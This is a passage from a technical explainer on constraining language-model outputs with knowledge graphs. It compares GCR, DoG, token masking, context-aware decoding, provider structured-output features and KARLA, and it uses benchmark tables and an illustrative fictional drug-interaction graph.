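The small model needs training for its part. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 210,000 examples, each made up of a question, a shortest path from its entities to an answer, and the answer itself. This took about 14.5 hours on two data-centre GPUs. The results, in per cent, compare GCR with retrieval systems and with ChatGPT on its own:

| System | WebQSP Hit | WebQSP F1 | CWQ Hit | CWQ F1 |
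|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no graph | 59.3 | 43.5 | 34.7 | 30.2 |
| RoG | 85.7 | 70.8 | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| GNN-RAG combined with RoG | 90.7 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 60.4 |
| GCR with ChatGPT | 92.6 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 60.9 |
| GCR with GPT-4o-mini | 92.2 | 74.1 | 75.8 | 61.7 |

GCR clearly leads on Hit for CWQ. Its F1 is about level with that of the best retrieval system, given how many errors the answer keys contain. It took 3.6 seconds per WebQSP question, against 2.6 for RoG and 16.1 for Think-on-Graph, and used the fewest input tokens of the three because the trie holds the graph outside the prompt.

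Luo and colleagues got their best results on WebQSP with two hops and ten paths. Allowing three or four hops lowered the scores, which they attribute to noise from the extra paths. With 20 paths instead of ten, GCR found more of the right answers, but its F1 fell. The hop limit hurts performance on harder questions. On CWQ, GCR's F1 was 62.4 for questions that need two hops and 43.8 for those that need three or more, though RoG also did badly on the harder group, with 37.8.

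Because the graph enters only through the trie, changing the graph does not require retraining. Using ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge, instead of Freebase, GCR raised ChatGPT's accuracy on a commonsense test from 79% to 85%. The test had only 100 questions, so the gain was six more correct answers.

### What GCR's constraint contributed

Every path that GCR wrote for a correctly answered question existed in the graph. The masking rule guarantees this, so the result without the constraint is more informative. Without it, only 48.1% of the paths that accompanied correct answers on CWQ existed in the graph, even though the same model had been fine-tuned on about 210,000 examples with real Freebase paths. Removing the constraint barely changed GCR's Hit score.

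The constraint therefore made the stated reasons real without making many more answers right, at least on CWQ. On WebQSP, removing it lowered both the Hit score and the share of real paths. The CWQ result may be because the final model can often recover a correct answer from a good draft or from its parametric knowledge, even when the path is made up. In such cases, the constraint greatly helps someone who intends to check the path but does little for someone who only wants the answer.

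Other tests show that GCR's performance depends heavily on how well the model chooses among permitted paths. When Luo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, GCR's Hit score on WebQSP was 28.25% without fine-tuning and 92.74% with it. Both versions used the same trie, so both could write only real paths.

| Model that writes the paths | Preparation | WebQSP Hit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 28.25 |
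| Llama 3.1 8B | A few examples in the prompt | 33.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 38.53 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | Fine-tuned | 87.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned | 92.74 |

ChatGPT wrote the final answers in all five rows. It scored 59.3% with no graph, much higher than it did with ten real but badly chosen paths. A fine-tuned model with half a billion parameters also did far better than a model with 70 billion that was not fine-tuned. The models without fine-tuning had to pick among Freebase's technical relation names without seeing where each one led. Models learn which relations tend to lead to answers through fine-tuning, and the mask cannot supply that knowledge.

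The general model was important too. When Luo and colleagues took the small model's draft answers as final, F1 fell from 73.2 to 57.0 on WebQSP and from 60.9 to 39.4 on CWQ, well below RoG. Most of the loss was in precision, since ten drafts include many wrong answers. F1 was slightly lower still, at 52.9 and 37.5, when they skipped the small model and gave ChatGPT every two-hop path. GCR's scores depend on both a small model trained to generate paths and a capable general model, and the table of results does not isolate the mask's effect.

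### Decoding on Graphs

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding on Graphs*, tried to avoid training altogether. Their system, DoG, puts the graph in the prompt as well as in the mask. The model reads a list of triples, about 120 per question on WebQSP and CWQ, and three worked examples. It then writes what Li and colleagues call a well-formed chain, in which every triple must exist in the graph and include an entity from the question or an earlier triple.

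To enforce the second condition, the allowed set grows as the chain does. It starts with the triples that contain the question's entity. When the model finishes a triple, software adds every triple in the graph that shares an entity with it:

S ← S ∪ {(e, r, e′) ∈ G : e or e′ occurs in the triple just written}

where S is the set of triples that the model may write next and G is the graph. For a question about Velorin, S begins with the three triples that start there. After the model writes (Velorin, interacts_with, Tasmide), it may also write (Tasmide, belongs_to, class K). That in turn opens up (Corvane, belongs_to, class K), because either end of a triple will do. DoG can thus follow the pharmacist's reasoning all the way to Corvane, which GCR's two-hop trie cannot do in this graph.

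The mask applies only inside triples. After completing a triple, the model writes freely, usually a sentence on what the triple shows, until it either writes a marker that opens another triple or gives its answer. In these free passages, it might remark that Corvane could also interact with Velorin, or it might mention Orlex.

Li and colleagues tested DoG on WebQSP, CWQ and 2WikiMultiHopQA, leaving out questions whose answer was not in the graph. They measured how often the system's first answer was right. One comparison system provides a clean test of the mask because it uses the same prompt and writes the same kind of chain, but with no constraint. A second comparison system answers directly, without writing triples. The DoG figures here are for the simplest version, which keeps one chain at a time.

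| Model and benchmark | Direct answer | Chain, no mask | Chain with mask (DoG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, WebQSP | 87.55 | 89.88 | 91.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CWQ | 67.10 | 72.14 | 75.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 54.58 | 80.92 | 83.99 |
| Gemma 2 9B, WebQSP | 84.95 | 88.07 | 90.27 |
| Gemma 2 9B, CWQ | 60.68 | 67.48 | 70.77 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 58.85 | 80.00 | 82.30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, WebQSP | 88.72 | 92.22 | 92.67 |
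| Qwen 2.5 7B, CWQ | 67.41 | 71.42 | 73.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 50.92 | 79.97 | 82.98 |

The mask improved results in all nine cases, by 0.5 to 3.4 points. Writing out the triples helped more in every case, adding 21 to 29 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA without any constraint. Most of DoG's advantage over a direct answer therefore comes from having the model work step by step through a graph it can read.

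The mask had a clearer effect on the chains themselves. Li and colleagues had a known correct chain to compare with for 4,843 of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions. The mask cut the share of triples that broke the rules for a well-formed chain from between 11% and 20%, depending on the model and the length of the chain, to zero. The chains also moved closer to the known ones. On questions of more than two hops, Llama's F1 for triples rose from 66.8 to 79.9, although Gemma's rose only from 68.1 to 68.8. Even with the mask, the models often wrote real triples that the question did not call for.

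Two further tests show that the contents of the prompt still matter with a mask in place. Both used the version of DoG that keeps two chains at a time. In the first, the prompt contained only the triples the model was currently allowed to write. Qwen's score on CWQ fell from 73.7 to 68.5, and Llama's from 76.1 to 74.7. Li and colleagues suggest that including distant triples helps a model plan its first steps. In the second test, they replaced the graph with a smaller one chosen by GNN-RAG's trained retriever. This raised the three models' scores on CWQ by 7.5 to 10.7 points, two to five times the gain from the mask, but slightly lowered their scores on WebQSP.

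Without fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 28% on WebQSP as GCR's path-writer and 91% in DoG. The figures are not directly comparable, since DoG used a trimmed graph and an easier selection of questions. Still, a gap of over 60 points suggests that a mask works much better when the model can read the options before choosing.

### Newer versions of the idea

GCR and DoG both date from 2024, as do most of the models they used. A current model would probably choose better paths without training, but how much better is unclear. When GCR used an untrained model to write paths, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters added only ten points.

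*To Know is to Construct* (2026) keeps the trie but fills it with concepts from the memory of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps. When the agent looks something up, the model can name only concepts already stored. When a conversation brings up something new, the model writes freely and software adds the new concept to the trie. The allowed set therefore changes as the agent runs, and partly consists of the model's own earlier output. If the model records a concept wrongly, the mask will allow it from then on.

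Liu and colleagues list other variations. OntGQA restricts the model to types and relations that are compatible under the graph's ontology, the rules on which kinds of entity each relation can join. FiDeLiS limits candidates to those that are both connected and relevant to the question. Conformal Path Reasoning returns a set of paths with a statistical guarantee on how often such sets contain the answer, provided that new questions resemble those used for calibration.

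### Who can impose a constraint

Software must apply the mask after the model scores the possible next tokens and before one is chosen. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can do this. Free tools such as Outlines and XGrammar do the masking, and XGrammar is one of the main options in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models. GCR masked only the open model that writes its paths, and used ChatGPT for the final step, which needed no mask.

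With a closed model, the provider's servers choose the tokens, so users can impose only the kinds of constraint that the provider accepts. The usual kind is a schema for JSON, a text format made up of named fields. A schema specifies which fields a reply must have and can limit a field to a fixed list of values. According to OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, replies always follow the user's schema, including any such list. Anthropic launched a similar feature in beta in November 2025 and made it generally available in February 2026 (*Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*, 2025). According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Structured outputs*, the feature works by constrained decoding and also accepts simple text patterns. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes applying the same kind of constraint when a model calls an outside program, limiting the model's tokens to inputs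 that fit the program's schema.

A fixed list is enough to imitate part of GCR. An application could search the graph, then send a schema with two required fields: "path", limited to the four Velorin strings, and "answer", open to any text. Anthropic's system writes required fields in the order the schema gives them, so the model would choose a real path first and then answer freely. The list has to contain whole paths, because with separate lists for relations and entities, the model could combine "treats" with "Tasmide", although the graph has no such triple.

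Size limits make this harder for larger graphs. Xu and Bouyarmane report a ceiling of 1,000 listed values at OpenAI and failures at around 120 with Google's Gemini. For Anthropic, they infer a limit of a few hundred from its rule that a schema must compile within 180 seconds. The 120 or so triples in one of DoG's graphs would fit within OpenAI's limit and might just fit within Google's. A two-hop neighbourhood with thousands of paths would exceed both limits.

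A graph constraint also changes with every question, while these services work best when the schema stays the same. The provider must first compile each schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are valid. Ted Sanders of OpenAI said in a 2024 comment, quoted by the developer Simon Willison, that this step is why first requests are slow. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that its Bedrock service can take about 90 seconds to compile a new schema. Bedrock then stores the result for 24 hours, but this helps little if each question brings a new list of paths. DoG would be even harder to reproduce because its allowed set changes after every triple, and each change would need a new request.

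OpenAI and Anthropic both state that, despite their guarantees, a reply may break the schema if the model refuses for safety reasons or reaches its length limit. Anthropic adds that a listed value may be returned with different capitalization, so software that looks up the result in a graph should ignore case. Anthropic's JSON outputs also cannot be used with its citation feature, which links statements in an answer to passages in supplied documents.

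Anthropic also adds an explanation of the required format to the model's prompt whenever someone uses the feature. Because turning it on changes the prompt as well as restricting the output, outside users cannot measure the effect of the mask alone the way Li and colleagues did with open models.

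## Whether the difference is one of kind or of degree

In the Velorin example, retrieved triples cut the probability of Orlex from 0.5 to 0.02, and a mask cuts it to zero. On those numbers alone, a mask looks like a slightly stronger version of retrieval. The case for a difference in kind depends on the support, the set of outputs to which a model, with any constraint applied, gives a probability above zero. It has four steps:

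1. Text in the prompt changes the probabilities of outputs but leaves every output possible.
2. A mask removes outputs from the support.
3. Only a mask can therefore guarantee that a forbidden output will not appear, whatever the question and whichever model is running.
4. Such a guarantee is a different kind of assurance from a low error rate.

The first two steps follow from the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities:

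P(t) = exp(score(t)) / Σ_u exp(score(u))

A language model converts token scores into probabilities by taking their exponentials and normalizing, and the exponential of a finite number is never zero. Adding triples to the prompt changes the scores but leaves them finite, so every token keeps a nonzero probability. The same is true of an instruction such as "name only drugs from this list". A mask sets the scores of forbidden tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero.

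*Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) proves the guarantee for masks that enforce a grammar. At each step the mask permits only tokens after which the text can still become a valid string, and it lets the text end only when it is valid. Every finished output is therefore valid. The proof makes no assumption about the model's weights, so it covers a badly trained model as well as a good one. The trie of Velorin paths is a simple example of such a grammar. A model with random weights could write only one of its four paths, though its choice would be arbitrary, and with the same triples in its prompt but no mask it would write gibberish.

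The word "finished" matters because a reply that hits a length limit may stop partway through a path. A trie of two-hop paths at least has a longest path, so the model cannot keep writing inside it forever.

### Probabilities close to zero

In practice, software rarely draws from the full distribution. Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* that most modern models consider only their 50 most probable tokens at each step. Nucleus sampling, another common method, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 0.9. With both triples in the prompt, Tasmide (0.60) and Brenil (0.35) together pass that total, so nucleus sampling removes Orlex, which means retrieval has changed the support after all.

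But the cut-off depends on the model's ranking, not on the graph. When the search fails, as it did one time in ten, the probability of Orlex returns to 0.5, making it the most probable answer. Nucleus sampling keeps Orlex and raises its probability to 0.56 by dropping less likely names. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, is the most severe cut-off. It writes Orlex exactly when the search fails, so the overall probability of Orlex is 0.10, higher than the 0.068 from an ordinary random draw.

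A cut-off can also interfere with a mask. If the software first keeps only the 50 most probable tokens and the graph permits none of them, the model has no token to choose. Ye and colleagues, whose own method checks only the top 50, argue that this hardly matters because those tokens hold nearly all the probability. Their argument is weaker when the model gives high probability to names that the graph does not contain.

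A more practical objection is that a small enough probability can be treated as zero. Nobody worries about one wrong answer in a trillion, and the program that applies a mask may also have bugs. This is hard to dispute if the probability is known, but someone has to estimate it from tests. When n independent tests produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. A thousand tests without an error are compatible with an error rate of 0.3%, and showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million such tests. The estimate also covers only the kinds of question tested. An engineer can check a mask by examining the program, which also covers questions that nobody thought to test.

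A guarantee that every stated path exists in the graph is a different assurance from a high score, but it isn't more useful for every purpose. With an untrained model writing its paths, GCR, which has this guarantee, did far worse on WebQSP than RoG, which doesn't. RoG is a better choice than this version of GCR for someone who cares only about right answers, but its higher score doesn't guarantee that every path it states is in the graph.

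### A constraint that comes from a search

The software has to retrieve the allowed paths before it can restrict the model to them. In Luo and colleagues' system, a search from the question's entities determines which paths the model may write. The system guarantees that the model writes one of these paths, but not that the paths suit the question.

If a user asks about Velorine and the software starts from Velorin instead, every permitted path is about the wrong drug. A model that only reads the retrieved triples may still produce an answer that mentions the difference in spelling. A masked model is restricted to the permitted paths, so it cannot do this unless the designer has given it a way to decline.

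A failed search has a similar effect. Suppose the software puts the retrieved triples in the prompt and restricts the answer to the names in them. If the search fails and returns only the triple about gout, the model has to answer "gout".

| Answer | Triples in the prompt | Triples in the prompt and a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Tasmide or Brenil | 0.895 | 0.900 |
| Orlex | 0.068 | 0 |
| Anything else | 0.037 | 0.100 (always gout) |

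The mask eliminates Orlex but barely changes the share of right answers. After a failed search, the unmasked model would still have named Tasmide or Brenil four times in ten from its parametric knowledge, but the mask prevents this. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a mask cannot lower expected accuracy if the allowed set contains the correct answer, but a failed search breaks that condition. A user would at least recognise "gout" as a strange reply to a question about drug interactions, whereas if the search had returned the wrong drugs, the forced answer would have looked plausible.

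In their survey, Liu and colleagues treat building a constraint and applying it as separate operations, a distinction that helps show how far this objection reaches. Building the allowed set can fail in every way that retrieval can. Applying the constraint still ensures that the path stays inside that set, which nothing in ordinary retrieval does. The guarantee is therefore conditional on the set the search returns.

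### Masking as a form of conditioning

A mathematician could argue that both methods do the same thing. Retrieval gives the probability of an answer given the triples, and a mask gives the probability of an output given that it lies in the allowed set A. For an output w in A,

P(w | w ∈ A) = P(w) / P(A)

and for any other output the result is zero. On this view, the methods differ only in what stands to the right of the bar.

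However, the conditioning bar means something different in each case. Conditioning on the event "w lies in A" is a rule of probability theory, and it gives every output outside A a probability of zero by definition. Putting triples in a prompt gives a trained function a new input, and nothing forces its output to agree with them. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) reports that LLaMA, given a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, still answered "Two" when asked how many times Argentina had won.

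Token-by-token masking does not usually produce P(w | w ∈ A) either, as the three Velorin paths showed, and the difference can be large. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to starting a path with relation r1 and 0.4 to starting it with r2. Each relation leads to a single permitted entity, to which the model gives a probability of 0.1 after r1 and 0.9 after r2.

| Path | Model's own probability | Exact conditioning | Token-by-token masking |
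|---|---|---|---|
| r1, then its permitted entity | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.42 = 0.14 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 |
| r2, then its permitted entity | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.36 / 0.42 = 0.86 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 |

The model gave the r2 path six times the probability of the r1 path, yet masking makes the r1 path the more likely of the two. At r1, the mask checked only that some permitted entity could follow, even though the model gave that entity a low probability.

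Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, describe this distortion for constrained decoding in general. They asked Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time when unconstrained. They then imposed a grammar that permits only 00000 and the 16 five-digit strings beginning with 1. The model began with 0 about half the time, and the mask then forced it to write 00000. The mask guaranteed that every string fit the grammar, but only 30% of the strings ended in 1.

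To condition exactly, software would have to weight each token by the chance that the model, left to itself, would go on to complete a permitted output. With h for that chance, the probability of token t after text s is

P_exact(t | s) = P(t | s) × h(s, t) / h(s)

In the example, h is 0.1 after r1, 0.9 after r2 and 0.42 at the start, so r1 gets a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.42 = 0.14. Ordinary masking treats every h above zero as one. Alpay and Senturk prove that the two methods agree at a given step only if h is the same for all permitted tokens. Ye and colleagues show that the gap can grow without limit as the model puts more of its probability outside the allowed set. An untrained model is likely to put more of its probability there when it is given Freebase's technical relation names.

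A simple remedy for a handful of paths is to have the model score every path in full, then draw one in proportion to the scores. This takes too long for very large sets. Letting the model write freely and discarding any path that isn't permitted is also exact, but it would discard 58% of attempts in the r1 and r2 example, and far more if the model rarely wrote a permitted path.

Ye and colleagues combine the two ideas. Their method draws a path by masking and keeps it with a probability equal to the product of the Z values along it, where Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens at a step. If it rejects the path, it draws again. Masking picks the r1 path with probability 0.6 and the method keeps it with probability 0.1, so each draw yields that path with probability 0.06. For the r2 path the probability is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, which restores the right proportion between the two. After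 a set number of rejections, the method uses an approximation instead.

One test of the correction was to choose the right Wikipedia page for a name in a text, out of 5.9 million titles. An ordinary trie raised one model's average F1 only from 0.764 to 0.768, while the correction raised it to 0.800. On a search for entities in DBpedia, a knowledge graph drawn from Wikipedia, a model with no special training scored 0.340 for relevance with no constraint, 0.600 with the trie and 0.735 with the correction.

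Park and colleagues' own correction uses earlier outputs to adjust h, which starts at one for both relations. If the first draw takes r1, after which 90% of the probability is forbidden, the software lowers h there to 0.1. On the next draw, r1 has a probability of 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.40) = 0.13. Once the software has also tried r2, the probabilities are exact. However, the correction needs repeated draws for the same question.

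Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, avoid the repetition by training a small model to predict h. On average across several grammars, the result was four to five times closer to exact conditioning than masking was, by a standard measure of distance between distributions. It took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, whereas Park and colleagues' method took up to 20 times as long. But the small model has to be fitted to each grammar using 1,000 sample outputs, which would be awkward for a graph constraint because it changes with every question. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model itself to suit the constraint, which raised scores by an average of 9.8 points over greedy decoding with a mask.

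The bias is a defect that is easy to miss because every output looks valid. It does not affect the argument about support, since exact conditioning and masking rule out the same outputs and differ only in how they distribute probability among the rest. Özgü and colleagues note that their correction keeps the mask's guarantee because it reweights only tokens that the mask permits.

### Steering without forbidding

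The view that the difference is one of degree gets its best support from methods that adjust the next-token probabilities, as a mask does, but forbid nothing. Shi and colleagues introduced one of the best known, context-aware decoding. The software runs the model twice at each step, with and without the retrieved text, and exaggerates the difference:

P_new(t) ∝ P(t | with text) × [P(t | with text) / P(t | without text)]^α

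The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one. With α = 0 nothing changes. The effect of α = 1 on the Velorin example, with "others" counted as one token, is as follows:

| Next token | Without triples | With triples | Context-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasmide | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.493 |
| Brenil | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.503 |
| Orlex | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| Others | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.004 |

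Orlex is now about 60 times less likely than with retrieval alone. But if the search fails and the retrieved text doesn't change the model's probabilities, the ratio is one for every token and Orlex stays at 0.5.

Researchers often test such methods on NQ-Swap, a set of passages in which another name replaces the right answer, so that a reply that follows the passage differs from the one the model has memorised. In 2023, context-aware decoding raised the share of LLaMA 30B's answers that matched the passage from 9.6% to 37.7%. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, repeated the test on six newer models, whose average F1 was 56.9 with ordinary sampling and 62.4 with context-aware decoding. Their own method, which separately amplifies the effect of the passage and of the instruction to use it, reached 64.9. All of these scores are well below 100, so steering makes models follow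 a passage more often but does not guarantee that they will.

Steering can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. On ordinary passages, which state the true fact, context-aware decoding did this to 7.1% of the answers that plain sampling had got right, and Lee and colleagues' method did it to 3.7%.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, place context-aware decoding and several of its successors on a single dial, τ:

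P_τ(t) ∝ P(t | without text)^(1−τ) × P(t | with text)^τ

At τ = 0 the retrieved text has no effect, at τ = 1 the model's output is its ordinary output with the text in context, and τ = 2 is context-aware decoding with α = 1. If a token has a probability above zero both with and without the retrieved text, it still does at any finite τ, so changing τ does not change the support, the set of tokens the model can produce.

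At higher settings, the method increasingly favours the token whose probability the text raised by the largest factor. In the example, that is Brenil, which became 3.5 times as likely, while Tasmide became twice as likely. In the limit, the method would exclude Tasmide even though it is an equally correct answer, so raising the setting does not bring the method closer to a graph mask either.

High settings also damaged the text in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. With α = 1, Llama 3 8B's exact-match score on Natural Questions fell from 31.6% to 14.8%. They attribute the drop to the model continuing to write after it had answered. Mistral 7B produced rows of underscores and scraps of web pages. Lee and colleagues found much milder damage, perhaps because their models had all been trained to follow instructions.

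A simple penalty on forbidden tokens comes closer to a mask. In *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025), disallowed tokens receive a penalty γ, and an infinite penalty is a hard mask. If software subtracts γ from the raw scores of all names that the graph does not permit, the weak model's probability of writing Orlex falls smoothly:

| Penalty γ | Probability of Orlex |
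|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.00006 |
| Infinite | 0 |

For this model and this question, a penalty of 10 has practically the same effect as a mask. But another model might give Orlex such a high probability that the permitted names share only a millionth. With the same penalty of 10, it would still write Orlex 98% of the time. For any one model and question, an engineer can find a finite penalty that makes Orlex as unlikely as required. The methods lie on a continuous scale, but only the infinite penalty at its end is guaranteed to work for every model, without any knowledge of the model's scores.

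A graph can also make some outputs more likely without ruling out others. *GRAD* (2025) describes a system that looks up the current token in a graph of which tokens follow which in a collection of text. It adds a score to each recorded successor and leaves the other tokens' scores unchanged. The graph links tokens rather than entities, but a designer could do the same with triples. Tasmide and Brenil would get a bonus, and Orlex would remain possible without one. A method that uses a graph while the model writes therefore does not necessarily restrict the output. Liu and colleagues similarly separate graph mechanisms that score alternatives from those that filter, mask or gate them.

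### Who enforces the limit

These objections leave a real but narrow difference in kind. With retrieval or steering, whether the output stays within the graph depends on the model, so any claim about the result needs evidence of how that model behaves. With a mask, software enforces the limit, and an engineer can prove from the program and the allowed set that no finished path will fall outside that set. The proof does not show that the set suits the question or that the model will choose well from it, so a masked system needs as much testing on those points as an unmasked one.

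A designer can use both. *NaviGATE* (2026) presents a system for multimodal knowledge graphs, which attach material such as images to their entities. The system computes the model's scores with and without retrieved material and shifts them by the difference, with a setting for the strength. It then masks every token that does not continue the name of an entity in the graph. The shift affects which names are likely, and the mask ensures that the chosen name is in the graph. The mask is a looser constraint than a trie of paths. On the Velorin graph, it would rule out an invented drug but still permit "gout" as the name of a drug that interacts with Velorin.

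## Designs that fall between retrieval and restriction

Putting triples in a prompt is a clear case of retrieval and masking tokens with a trie is a clear case of restriction, but many working systems do neither, or do some of each. It helps to classify these systems by what enforces the limit, which part of the output it covers, and what happens when the graph has no answer.

Liu and colleagues distinguish four operations that would treat Orlex, the drug that does not interact with Velorin, in different ways. Scoring ranks Orlex below Tasmide but leaves both available. Filtering removes Orlex from the candidates before the model reads them. Masking prevents the model from writing the name. Gating lets the model finish a sentence or query that involves Orlex, then stops it from going further. None of the four checks whether the output has the right meaning, which Liu and colleagues treat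 as a separate matter.

### An instruction to use only the retrieved facts

TigerGraph, a graph database vendor, uses the phrase "graph-constrained generation" more loosely than researchers do. Its web page *Reducing AI Hallucinations* (2025) contrasts it with "graph-augmented retrieval", in which the model queries the graph and writes an answer that cites the results. In graph-constrained generation, the model may use only the facts that the pipeline returns, and access controls filter those facts during retrieval. The page's example is a chatbot that answers questions about loan eligibility from a lender's stored rules and never invents a condition.

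The filter acts on what the model reads. If it holds back another customer's record, the model cannot copy that record from its prompt. But the filter cannot stop the model from adding a condition that appears in none of the stored rules. TigerGraph also recommends guardrails such as grounding checks for both designs, so they do not explain the difference.

An instruction such as "use only these facts" is a form of guidance, even when it works very well. Like any other text in the prompt, it can make an output less likely but cannot rule it out.

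In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) measured how well a similar instruction works. They took 400 entities from YAGO, a general-purpose knowledge graph, and gave each one all the facts of another entity of the same type. Paris, for example, might receive the population and area of London. Software then put the facts about the entity in the prompt of a small model, Qwen3 4B, with an instruction to answer based on that context. The model gave the altered answer to 87.3% of 1,072 questions. For the quarter of entities most popular on Wikipedia, the figure was 77.8%. Some errors repeated the original answer from training.

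The prompt did not say "only", and Crespin and colleagues accept that its wording affects the result. A larger model with a stricter instruction would probably do better, but measuring the improvement would require rerunning the test.

The same uncertainty applies when the graph doesn't contain the answer. A prompt can instruct the model to respond that it has no answer, but the model may guess instead, as it often did in Han and colleagues' tests when given GraphRAG's high-level reports.

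### A lookup in the middle of a sentence

In KARLA, a system built by Crespin and colleagues, the model writes the sentence and the graph supplies the factual value. When the model reaches a fact, it writes a special token that stands for a relation, followed by the name of the subject. Software pauses the model, matches the name to an entity and finds a triple with that entity and relation. It inserts the third part of the triple into the text with a short description, and the model continues writing.

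To complete "Velorin interacts with", the model would write the token for interacts_with and the name Velorin. Software would then insert either Tasmide or Brenil, because it picks at random when several triples fit. The model's own probabilities for the two names don't affect the choice. The effect is like that of a trie with a single branch. The lookup cannot return Orlex, but the model can still write that name as ordinary text without looking anything up.

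The model has to learn when to write a lookup and which relation to choose. Crespin and colleagues sampled facts from YAGO and from PrimeKG, a biomedical graph, and had GPT-5 mini turn them into short encyclopaedic paragraphs with the lookups marked. The sampling favoured relations that had come up least often, so that rare ones got enough examples. This produced 36,929 paragraphs for YAGO's 99 relations and 10,470 for PrimeKG's 18. Training on them lowers

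L = −Σ_t m_t log P(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1})

where x_t is the t-th token, and m_t is 0 for tokens that come from the graph and 1 for all others. The model is therefore trained to write the lookup for a city's population, but gets no training on the number itself. Adding a drug to the graph requires only new triples. Adding a relation requires a new token and more training.

The researchers replaced the value with a failure token in a tenth of the training lookups. This teaches the model to fall back on its parametric knowledge when the graph has no matching triple. The Velorin graph gives no class for Brenil, so looking it up would fail, and the model would write whichever class seemed likely. The failure token stays in the raw output, so an application could warn the reader that the claim did not come from the graph.

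The fallback is about as accurate as the model alone. Crespin and colleagues tested KARLA on the questions about little-known entities in PopQA, a set of short factual questions. When they made every lookup fail, KARLA's accuracy was between 17.7% and 27.2%, depending on the size of the model. The same models without KARLA's training or any graph scored between 16.4% and 27.3%.

With the graph available, Crespin and colleagues compared KARLA with one-hop graph RAG, the method in the altered-facts test that puts an entity's triples in the prompt. FActScore, the second measure in the table, is the percentage of claims in generated biographies that Wikipedia supports.

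| Model | PopQA, KARLA | PopQA, graph RAG | FActScore, KARLA | FActScore, graph RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 78.6 | 54.5 | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 79.0 | 55.0 | 53.7 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.9 | 56.2 | 58.9 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.6 | 58.7 | 57.3 | 58.2 |

KARLA scores far higher than graph RAG on PopQA, but its method of inserting values does not explain the whole gap. KARLA also gives the model a short description of each entity. Without the descriptions, the smallest model scored 56.0, barely more than graph RAG, while the larger models still beat graph RAG by about 8 to 11 points. KARLA's models were also trained for the task, whereas graph RAG relied on a prompt.

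The paper's figures show graph RAG slightly ahead of KARLA on biographies at three of the four sizes, although its text puts KARLA ahead there too. KARLA's biographies included more supported claims in total because they contained more claims, around 40 each compared with just over 30. At least 41% of KARLA's claims still lacked support. The lookups guarantee only the values they insert, and most of a biography is ordinary text. Even in test paragraphs written around YAGO facts, the graph supplied only 22% of the tokens.

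KARLA did clearly better on the altered facts. With the same 4B model, it gave the graph's answer to 96.1% of the questions. For questions about the most popular entities, the figure was 95.6%, compared with 77.8% using the instruction. A strong memory of the original fact makes little difference when software copies the new one into the text.

Most of the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong relation or entity. On test paragraphs, KARLA's models chose the same relation as the reference text in 87% to 91% of YAGO lookups and 95% to 98% of PrimeKG lookups. A wrong relation can bring in a real fact that does not fit the sentence. For example, "gout" could be inserted after "Velorin interacts with".

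Shrivastava, Nandu and Mundotiya (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization*, use insertion to preserve details in customer-support replies. Software builds a small graph from the customer's message and replaces details such as order numbers with placeholders. The model writes a reply in the required tone, and the software then restores the details. This method preserved more details than a version without the graph, but Shrivastava and colleagues describe the recovery rate as modest. The software can restore a detail only if the model included its placeholder in the reply.

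### A query whose result is the answer

A model can also write a query and let a database answer it. For the question about Velorin's interactions, it would write a SPARQL query to find every x in a triple (Velorin, interacts_with, x). The database would return exactly Tasmide and Brenil. The model's probabilities affect which query it writes, but not what that query returns.

Queries can also count, sort and combine facts, so they can return values that no path in the graph contains. If a user asks how many drugs interact with Velorin, a correct query returns 2. The true number is 3, but the graph lacks the triple for Corvane, and the user cannot tell from the answer that a fact is missing.

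A query with no matches returns an empty result, which is easier to notice but hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues explain that the empty result may be correct, but it is also possible that the query misrepresents the question or that the graph is incomplete. An empty result for interactions between the drugs Velorin and Corvane, for example, does not show that they are safe together.

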